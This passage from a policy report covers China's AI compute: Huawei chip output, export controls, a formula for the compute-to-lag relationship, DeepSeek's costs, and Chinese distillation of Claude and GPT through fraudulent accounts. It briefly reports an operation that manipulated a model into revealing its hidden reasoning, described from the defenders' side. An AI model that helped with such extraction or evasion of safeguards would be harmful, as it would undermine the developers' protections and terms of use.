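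Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. Shan and Patel, who consider Huawei's software already mature, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. Until then, Huawei's Ascend chips can help with training indirectly, because each one that serves users frees an Nvidia chip for other work.

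### The data centre at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units to calculate how much heat these could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers could draw. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running. To estimate which chips were inside, they assumed that Huawei installed chips four months after selling them.

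The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older 910B chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The satellite images don't show the chips themselves, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. By these estimates, Colossus 2 also has more computing capacity than all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

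Power is less of a problem for Huawei than chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power for computers at the Horinger site at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. New Nvidia chips use about 2 kilowatts each including cooling, or roughly 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. China can supply the extra electricity, but Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when a building meant for Ascend 950s should open.

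### Controls on chipmaking equipment

The American rules of October 2022 also restricted chipmaking equipment for Chinese factories producing advanced processors and memory, and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. In 2023 the Netherlands, which already blocked exports of EUV machines, restricted some of the better DUV machines, and Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export controls.

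The allies' rules are still looser than the American ones. Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used them with multipatterning to make advanced processors, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls. Epoch AI notes that the rules cover the American firm Lam Research's machines for etching vertical holes in memory stacks, but not those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Many American restrictions also apply to particular companies or factories, and China "easily bypasses" them with front companies, according to Senator Pete Ricketts, quoted in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* from the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner.

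Ricketts and Baumgartner sponsored the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced equipment in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines. The department could claim authority over ASML's machines because they contain American technology, including light sources made in San Diego. The bill also tightens restrictions on five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, and their subsidiaries, according to MeriTalk.

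Ending ASML's servicing could reduce output from the lithography machines China already has, which a ban on new sales doesn't affect. These machines need regular calibration and spare parts, and multipatterning makes each one do more work per chip. Chinese factories would presumably stockpile parts before servicing ended. In 2022, BIS refused to give six months' notice because that would have allowed stockpiling, and a 150-day deadline gives factories almost as much time.

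Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports the Dutch objection that countries should set their own export rules. China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The MATCH Act may pass soon despite the Dutch objection. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, published on 8 December, includes the act, but both houses of Congress still have to vote.

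The MATCH Act may matter less for packaging, where Huawei is looking for its next improvement. Huawei plans to stack processor dies to fit more transistors into the same area without finer lines. Most of the equipment for joining two layers is free of export controls, and Chinese companies are good at packaging. Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone processors. At the defect rate assumed above, about half of two-die stacks of phone processors would work, compared with less than 2% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and doesn't plan to stack the processors in an Ascend chip until 2030.

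### Have the controls made China more self-sufficient?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting sales only pushes Chinese competitors to build their own machines faster. He has billions of dollars of sales to protect, but there is evidence for his view in AI chips. Huawei's output has nearly doubled in a year. The company used to struggle to win customers from Nvidia, but in September it shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The state also provides money and presses buyers to choose local chips. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) mentions planned investment of $532 billion over five years and a DeepSeek plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Both figures need confirmation, but an order for 160,000 would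 take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

The controls have probably helped Huawei most in software. DeepSeek's engineers know how to get a lot out of limited hardware, and in September they released Ascend versions of several of their main programming tools. They would have little reason to do this work if they could buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted. Other developers can now use these tools, which makes switching to Huawei easier for them too.

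China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the 2022 controls, as supporters of controls usually reply, but the history helps their case less than it seems to. 凤凰网科技 traces the industry's change of attitude to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, itself an export control. The national semiconductor policy of 2014 is better evidence because it came before both the listing and the 2022 controls. It shows that Beijing wanted its own industry anyway, but it can't show that private companies would have bought Huawei's chips without being cut off from better ones.

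China can become more self-sufficient in chips without having more of them. Export controls have raised the Chinese-made share of China's chips partly by keeping out foreign ones, and they have also made Huawei's own chips worse. Without the controls, Huawei could order processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung, and China would have more computing power but a less independent chip industry. So far, the controls seem to have sped up China's effort to build that industry while reducing its output. That suits an American policy of delay, but only until Chinese factories can replace what they have lost.

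### Forecasts to 2030

Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). In Epoch AI's detailed forecast, Huawei makes about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Memory stops being Huawei's main problem around then. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two puts Nvidia about 200 times ahead in total computing power in 2026 and 100 times ahead in 2028.

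Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at least 13 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia should already be making in 2028.

Chinese chipmakers could meet domestic demand more easily than they could match Nvidia, because Chinese developers have less to spend on chips. But neither Epoch AI nor the Council on Foreign Relations predicts when they might meet it. The Council expects the shortage to get worse because demand is growing exponentially. It calculates that importing three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until at least 2028 or 2029.

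A Chinese EUV machine could change the forecasts for the 2030s. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. ASML took more than ten years to get from its first research machines to mass production. A Chinese team may be faster because it knows that the method works and can study existing parts, but a factory machine has to print thousands of wafers a day for years with very few faults.

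Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines of this kind until after 2030. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, thinks China might master EUV by then and could overtake the United States in computing power afterwards, as American data centres run short of electricity. Both expect China to remain behind this decade.

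## How a shortage of computing power affects Chinese models

China will probably have far less computing power than the United States for the rest of the decade. How much that slows the development of its models depends on the size of the shortage and on how quickly newer chips and better methods make up for it.

### Adding up China's compute

The fullest public count of China's computing power is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. It adds up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented, for a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The table uses ChinaTalk's figures except for its smuggling estimate of 452,000, which is replaced by a later and better-documented estimate from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

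| Source of compute, to about the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 3.05 million | |

China has about 15% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The measure ignores memory speed, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought lawfully count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The total therefore somewhat understates China's capacity to serve users.

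Epoch AI first estimated smuggling from alleged cases, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 250,000. Epoch AI then assumed that investigators and reporters had found roughly a quarter of all smuggling, though it considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. A second estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their orders, was somewhat higher. Both estimates depend heavily on guesses about undetected trade.

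Rented chips are just as hard to count. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would say. The Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimates imply that Chinese customers rent about 460,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, also roughly a million H100-equivalents.

Chinese companies use much more computing power than they lawfully own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts their share of the world's leading AI chips at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Those chips provide more than half of China's computing power, and the United States may still be able to cut off some of it.

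Official Chinese figures are higher. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes an academician who gives China 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%. Those shares may well include ordinary servers, as national computing statistics often do. Another official figure, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, is easier to compare. It puts China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that counts 16-bit operations, it is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, not far from the two million that the table lists as physically in China.

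ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino checked the total from the demand side. He estimated that Chinese AI services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. Chips used for serving are busy about 55% of the time, so the services need 431,000 of them, and training takes another 128,000. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million. The match with the supply-side count is only weak support for it, because a working share of 10% would have given 5.6 million and 30% would have given 1.9 million.

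China's share has probably fallen since. Nvidia should produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and supplies about two-thirds of new AI compute, so the world total should reach roughly 55 million by the end of the year. China gains 880,000 from Huawei and about 100,000 from licensed H200s. If smuggling has continued at its 2025 pace and rentals are still around a million, China will have about 4.5 million, or 8% of the total. SemiAnalysis's higher figure for smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 10%.

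### From a shortage to a lag of months

Suppose a leader and a follower use the same methods, and the follower always has 1/R of the leader's compute. Compute grows by a factor of c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, so effective compute grows by c × a. The follower reaches the leader's old level when this growth has made up the factor R. If L is the lag in years,

(c × a)^L = R, so L = ln R / ln(c × a).

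With c = 4 and a = 3, effective compute grows twelvefold each year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 11 months behind (ln 10 / ln 12 = 0.93 years), and one with a quarter is about 7 months behind. The lag is short because the leader had only a twelfth of its current effective compute a year ago.

Halving the follower's compute adds 3.3 months to its lag, however much compute it had before. To double the lag, the United States would have to square the ratio of its compute to the follower's, for example from 4 to 16 or from 10 to 100. Each extra month of lag requires cutting the follower's compute by a further 19%.

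Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, while the world's total AI compute grows 3.3-fold. In 2024, its researchers estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, close to a threefold gain per year. Their uncertainty range ran from five to 14 months, and the last row of the table uses the five-month figure.

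| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Lag if R = 4 | Lag if R = 7 | Lag if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 3× | 7.3 months | 10.2 months | 12.1 months |
| 4× | 3× | 6.7 months | 9.4 months | 11.1 months |
| 5× | 3× | 6.1 months | 8.6 months | 10.2 months |
| 5× | 5.3× | 5.1 months | 7.1 months | 8.4 months |

Some evidence supports the faster estimates of efficiency progress. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Test scores don't directly measure efficiency, but if methods are improving faster than they used to, the same shortage of computing power delays China by fewer months.

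The formula roughly fits current estimates. In *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026), Dan Wang writes that the United States has about seven times China's compute and a lead of six to nine months. Most of the lags measured since early 2025 are at or below the lower end of the R = 7 column, so Chinese developers seem to do slightly better than would be expected from their chips alone.

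One reason could be that national totals are a poor guide to how much compute any one company has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, part of a scenario about advanced AI, predicts that a fivefold advantage in compute would give a lead of only three to six months. It argues that both countries spread their chips over many companies and uses, so China could catch up by concentrating its own. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone was using 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute by the end of 2025, about as much as all of China. A Chinese national project could in theory have matched OpenAI, but only by taking chips from nearly everyone else in the country and getting Huawei and Nvidia hardware at many sites to work together.

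The formula also assumes that both sides know the same methods. American developers keep many of their methods secret, which lengthens the lag, but Chinese developers also learn from American models, which shortens it. Counting chips misses most of the capabilities that China derives from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong, attribute these to smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research, and distinguish them from the capabilities that China develops with its own compute, talent and data.

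It also treats R as constant. If China's share of world compute really fell from 15% to 8% in a year, R roughly doubled, which would add more than three months to the lag. The effect would be delayed because new chips take months to install and a new model takes months to train.

Finally, the formula treats all compute as interchangeable. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* discusses an interview in which Jensen Huang relied on the same idea to argue that China already has enough compute for frontier AI. "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" he asked, so why couldn't China just use four or ten times as many chips? That often works for serving users, but training is harder, as DeepSeek found when it could not complete its R2 run on Huawei's chips.

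A developer in Beijing can train a model inside one data centre in Malaysia, and the distance only affects how quickly its engineers see the results, though splitting a single run between Malaysia and China would be much harder. ChinaTalk therefore seems wrong, or at least to overstate the problem, when it says that long network delays also prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs.

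### Why efficient methods don't cancel the shortage

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better methods help both leaders and followers. A capability that used to be expensive becomes affordable for more developers (the access effect), and developers can get a better model out of the compute they already have (the performance effect). Followers therefore reach old capabilities cheaply while leaders use the same gains to go further. This is the main counterargument to the idea, later encouraged by DeepSeek's cheap models, that better methods would make chip controls pointless.

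Suppose a capability takes 1,000 units of compute, and the leader has 1,000 but the follower only 100. If efficiency triples every year and neither side gets more chips, the follower reaches that capability after about 25 months. By then the leader's 1,000 units can do what would once have taken 10,000, so the leader still has ten times as much effective compute as the follower.

The argument depends on the leader getting the new methods, which it usually can when DeepSeek publishes them. It is also weaker for tasks where improvements stop mattering beyond a certain point. Once a cheap model can translate a contract well enough, a customer has little reason to pay for a better one. For dangerous capabilities, such as writing working cyberattacks, a follower's model can do harm even if the leader's is far better. Pilz and his co-authors conclude that leaders will usually discover such capabilities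 first and should use the time before they spread to prepare defences. Efficiency gains are therefore compatible with a policy of delay, but they make it harder to keep a capability out of China permanently.

### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

A final training run takes only a small part of a developer's research compute, so a shortage may do more harm to the rest of its research. Researchers test most new ideas on small models first, and many ideas that work there fail on larger ones. A team with a tenth of the chips has to test fewer ideas or rely more on small tests. Over time this could slow its own efficiency gains, which the formula sets equal for both sides. A follower can avoid some of this testing by copying ideas that have already worked.

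Corvino estimates that all Chinese developers use about 298 million H100-hours a year for training, including 50 million for research beyond the production runs. OpenAI's $5 billion budget for research and development compute in 2024 would have bought about 2.5 billion hours at $2 an hour. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Corvino's estimate involves a lot of guesswork and assigns less than 5% of China's chips to training. But even if the true figure is four times his estimate, one American company had twice as much research compute as all of China.

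Reinforcement learning uses chips differently from the earlier stages of training. A model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which resembles serving users. It suits chips with fast memory, such as the H20, and the links between chips don't need to be as fast. This makes reinforcement learning easier for China than the earlier stages, but it competes with paying customers for the same chips. The competition gets worse as tasks get longer, because an agent that spends an hour repairing a program uses far more compute per attempt than one answering a mathematics question.

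Chinese companies have found ways to serve more users per chip. SemiAnalysis describes one called batching, in which a chip reads a model's parameters from memory once and applies them to many users' requests together. Large batches produce more answers per hour but make each user wait longer. Such methods have limits, and in 2025 DeepSeek's models still produced most of their text on Western chips.

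Comparisons between models can hide these disadvantages. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most of the tests Moonshot chose, but it needs nearly twice as much memory and reasons less efficiently. A country with few chips can run fewer copies of such a model than of a smaller, more efficient one.

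### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

Many people took DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's technical report puts the training run at 2.788 million H800-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $5.6 million.

DeepSeek's figure is believable for the training run it covers. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's figure therefore implies that each H800 ran at about a third of its top 16-bit speed, which is an ordinary rate. Corvino suspects that Chinese developers understate their compute to look efficient and to avoid attention from American regulators, and adds 50% to DeepSeek's figure, but the arithmetic gives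 little reason to do so for this run.

The $5.6 million in DeepSeek's report omits earlier research and experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, which together cost much more. It also excludes the training of R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3. At $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s cost about $60 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, including the weaker H20.

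Dario Amodei argued at the time that V3 was roughly on trend, because it came close to American models seven to ten months older and the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year. He leads a competitor and supports export controls, but his point follows from the access effect. V3 was also trained entirely on H800s, which the first version of the American rules allowed. DeepSeek's success with them is stronger evidence that the rule was badly drafted than that chips don't matter.

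### Evidence of delay

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as foreign ones to get the same result, with half of the gap due to model design and training methods and half due to data. In the formula, this fourfold gap adds almost seven months to the lag. Liang gave the interview before DeepSeek became famous, and he had no delayed product to excuse at the time.

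The technical report for DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute than the leading closed models. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at no more than 20%. He said that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's compute, while American companies could put large amounts into research on the next generation.

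Larger companies have since reported delays. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Tencent said in November 2026 that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly for a year and not return to its earlier pace until 2028. An analyst at Counterpoint Research blames American chip controls for both. The delays may have other causes, and it is easier to tell investors about a shortage than about a failed training run.

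Chinese services have also had to ration access. DeepSeek stopped selling credit to software developers for almost three weeks in February 2025 because it lacked server capacity, and Z.ai limited new subscriptions to its coding service in January 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which face no restrictions on buying chips, have limited heavy users too. Rationing shows that demand has grown faster than supply, which can happen with or without export controls.

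Chinese developers can also be short of computing power while chips elsewhere in the country sit idle. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes spare capacity in China in 2024, after many companies stopped training their own large models. Some supposed clusters of 10,000 chips were "fake". A developer that needs thousands of chips working together cannot use chips scattered over small sites, so part of China's total could not be used for frontier models.

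Moonshot's Kimi K3 is almost twice as large as DeepSeek V4, which suggests that the company had access to a lot of compute. But training compute also depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token and how much data it learned from. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more without overseas computing power. This forecast is the best evidence of Moonshot's supply, and it implies that at least half of the company's compute comes from abroad if each release takes a fixed amount.

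### The case that the controls failed

China was 15 to 18 months behind on GPT-4 and has been five to nine months behind on most models since early 2025. The United States tightened its controls several times over the same period. If the controls were meant to lengthen the lag, they seem to have failed.

Some critics say the controls never mattered much. Growth in Chinese demand for compute has greatly weakened one version of this argument, the "extreme bear case" on Chinese AI set out by Gwern (2024), a pseudonymous writer on AI. In Gwern's scenario, the country's problems were mainly on the demand side, so lifting the sanctions would have made little difference overall. Others argue that the controls forced useful adaptation. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how a culture of openness and better use of compute cut the cost of running models, and how developers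 are beginning to optimise their models for Chinese chips.

The formula predicts a steady lag for a follower whose share of compute stays the same, so a steady lag doesn't show that the controls had no effect. To show that the controls failed, critics would need evidence that the lag would have been just as long with free trade in chips.

The licence applications for 2026 give a rough idea of the difference. By May, Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell China 3.4 million chips. If all of them were H200s and had gone to China instead of other buyers, China would have about 7.9 million of the world's 55 million H100-equivalents, rather than 4.5 million. The rest of the world would have 6 times as much compute as China instead of 11 times, and China's lag would eventually shrink by about three months. This probably overstates the effect of American policy in 2026, because Washington approved far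 more chips than China received and Beijing kept many of them out. The estimate also leaves out any effect of the controls before 2026.

Nobody can observe a China without export controls, and every available comparison is flawed. Before October 2022, Chinese companies had free access to chips, but reasoning models and large-scale distillation did not yet exist. One could compare Chinese companies that rent many chips abroad with those that don't, but the richest and most capable companies rent the most. Europe can buy as many chips as it can pay for, yet on Epoch AI's index Mistral's best model in May 2025 scored four points below DeepSeek R1, released that January. Chips alone clearly aren't enough to produce a frontier model, but China has more engineers and larger AI companies than Europe, so it might well have done much better with Europe's access to chips.

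### Forecasts after the November rule

The new rule on rented chips could have been a cleaner test of how a compute shortage affects Chinese models, because it could cut off about a fifth of China's compute at once. Losing all of that fifth would add a little over a month to the lag. But American developers were also making distillation harder at the same time. In November, Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule, and one of the sources for a Reuters story in The Business Times blamed the delay partly on the safeguards against distillation.

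Z.ai adapted quickly. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says GLM-5.4 performs like models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm that, it will be another efficiency gain made under pressure, which American developers can try to copy.

A longer interval between releases increases the lag even if every new model is as good as planned. When Moonshot releases a major model every six months, its latest one is on average three months old. If it released one every 12 months, the average age would be six months, and the company would typically be three months further behind.

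Before the rule, the South China Morning Post reported a forecast that China's rented compute would grow from a million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a Russian report, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The rule therefore threatens more future compute than China rents now.

In late November, Ahmed forecast a lag of up to nine months. That would be a modest change, since Wang's current range has the same upper limit. If China's share of world compute is near 8%, nine months may be too low, unless distillation and copied methods continue to compensate for part of the shortfall.

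Export policy could still lengthen or shorten the lag considerably. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would add 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling, but less than 4 times as much if Washington allowed large sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, those ratios would correspond to lags of about 17 and 7 months if they lasted. The ratio for all installed chips would change more slowly, because both countries would keep the chips they already have.

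## Training on the outputs of American models

Chinese developers are slightly closer to the frontier than you would expect from their supply of chips. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one, could explain part of the difference. American companies often distill their own models, usually to make a smaller, cheaper version of a large one, but they object when Chinese companies distill Claude or GPT. Their terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China.

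### How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose a strong model, the teacher, has read "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. A weaker model, the student, gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The most complete form of distillation trains the student to reduce

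D = Σ p × ln(p / q),

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In this example D is 0.37, and it falls to zero when the two models agree exactly. The student learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more tempting mistake than Melbourne.

Alibaba tested this method on its own models and reported the results in its 2025 Qwen3 technical report. It trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and another to match a larger Qwen model's output probabilities. The second copy scored 74.4% on a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 67.6% for the first, and its training took a tenth of the computing time.

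A paying customer normally can't train a model to match another model's probabilities, because companies that sell access return text and at most the probabilities of a few leading candidates for each token. Distillation in the strict sense requires access to the model itself, as scaling01 notes. Anyone can do it with an open-weight model, including the few that American companies publish.

A customer can collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them, token by token. If an answer is "Canberra", the student trains only on that word and learns nothing about the alternatives, so it needs more examples. Imitation works much better if the answers include the teacher's reasoning, because the student then learns how to reach a result as well as the result itself. American companies mostly hide that reasoning or show customers a summary.

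A customer can also have the teacher score the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Each score takes only a few tokens of the teacher's output, and hiding the teacher's reasoning doesn't prevent the scoring. This method also lets the student find solutions that the teacher would not have written, whereas a student that only imitates its teacher will rarely surpass it.

### What imitation was worth in 2025

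DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 contains a fairly clean comparison between reinforcement learning and training on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on a 2024 mathematics contest, or about 14 of 30 problems. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, it scored 72.6%, or about 22 problems. R1 itself, which is about 20 times as large, scored 79.8%.

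OpenAI had reported 44.6% on that contest for o1-preview and 74.4% for the full o1, which it released three months later. Imitation therefore improved a small model in one subject by about as much as frontier models improved in three months, at a time when they were improving quickly.

The comparison favors distillation in two ways. It leaves out the cost of creating R1, which the developer of a student model avoids only if someone else has paid it. DeepSeek also had all of R1's reasoning, while customers of American companies usually see much less of a model's reasoning. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

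### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, which it said had used Claude partly to grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

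Anthropic made a further accusation in June, attributing 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank SCSP. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September and covered seven developers, with totals for five of them. The last column of the table assumes that Claude wrote an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange.

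| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Estimated tokens from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 302 billion |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 46 billion |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 24 billion |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 7 billion |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 0.8 billion |

The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate and over half of Alibaba's. There are no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax secretly owned a service that resold access to American models.

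Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude to serve their own customers, secretly passing it some of their requests and returning its answers as their own. It says Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the results. If the allegation is true, a person testing Kimi through Moonshot's website may sometimes have been testing Claude. Evaluators who download the published weights avoid that problem.

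Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in Moonshot's case, matches with the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the firms it accuses and supports export controls.

OpenAI has made similar charges with fewer numbers. In a 12 February memo to the House Select Committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The memo said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, according to a Reuters story in The News. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes an operation to extract hidden reasoning that began in the first week of July. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating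 the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations.

The accused companies have said little about the detailed charges. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the memo. Alibaba denied a separate allegation about chip supply. DeepSeek gave its fullest answer before any of these reports appeared. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web pages containing AI-written text. Mahmood (2026), who has written on AI for the America First Policy Institute, told the House China committee the opposite, calling R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack.

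### How large is the harvest?

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, or 380 billion tokens if Claude's replies average 2,000 tokens each. A short answer might take 500 tokens and a long piece of reasoning 10,000, so the total could be anywhere from 95 billion to 1.9 trillion. The estimate counts only Claude's replies because the student model is trained on those. It leaves out the text that customers send to Claude, which can be far longer than the reply when an agent is working on a large program.

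The amount of text collected from Claude is small compared with the data used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Alibaba pre-trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so its 302 billion tokens from Claude would be less than 1% of that. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, the share would be about 4%. Chinese developers therefore could not have built their base models mainly from Claude's answers.

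The amount of output collected is very large compared with what is used in post-training, which teaches a model to reason and complete tasks. The R1 experiment used 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens if they averaged 5,000 tokens each. Alibaba collected 75 times as much. In ten days, Z.ai, which has the second-smallest total in the table, put 770,609 exchanges through its system for cleaning up Claude's reasoning, nearly as many as the examples DeepSeek had used.

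The tokens are also cheap. At an assumed $25 per million, Alibaba's 302 billion would have cost $7.5 million. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 produces 100 tokens a second when running a large model, which is probably too low, generating them all would take about 840,000 chip-hours. That is 0.3% of what Chinese developers use for training in a year, according to an estimate by ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino. The tokens' value lies in the research and failed experiments it took to make a model that could generate them.

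These figures weaken part of Anthropic's case for chip controls. In February, the company argued that extraction at scale needs advanced chips, so a ban on chips also limits distillation. But training a model on 302 billion tokens takes less than 1% of the compute needed to train it on 36 trillion. Anthropic is right that distillation requires a strong base model and that building one takes a lot of chips, but a developer that already has one needs very little compute for the distillation itself.

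### Closing the accounts

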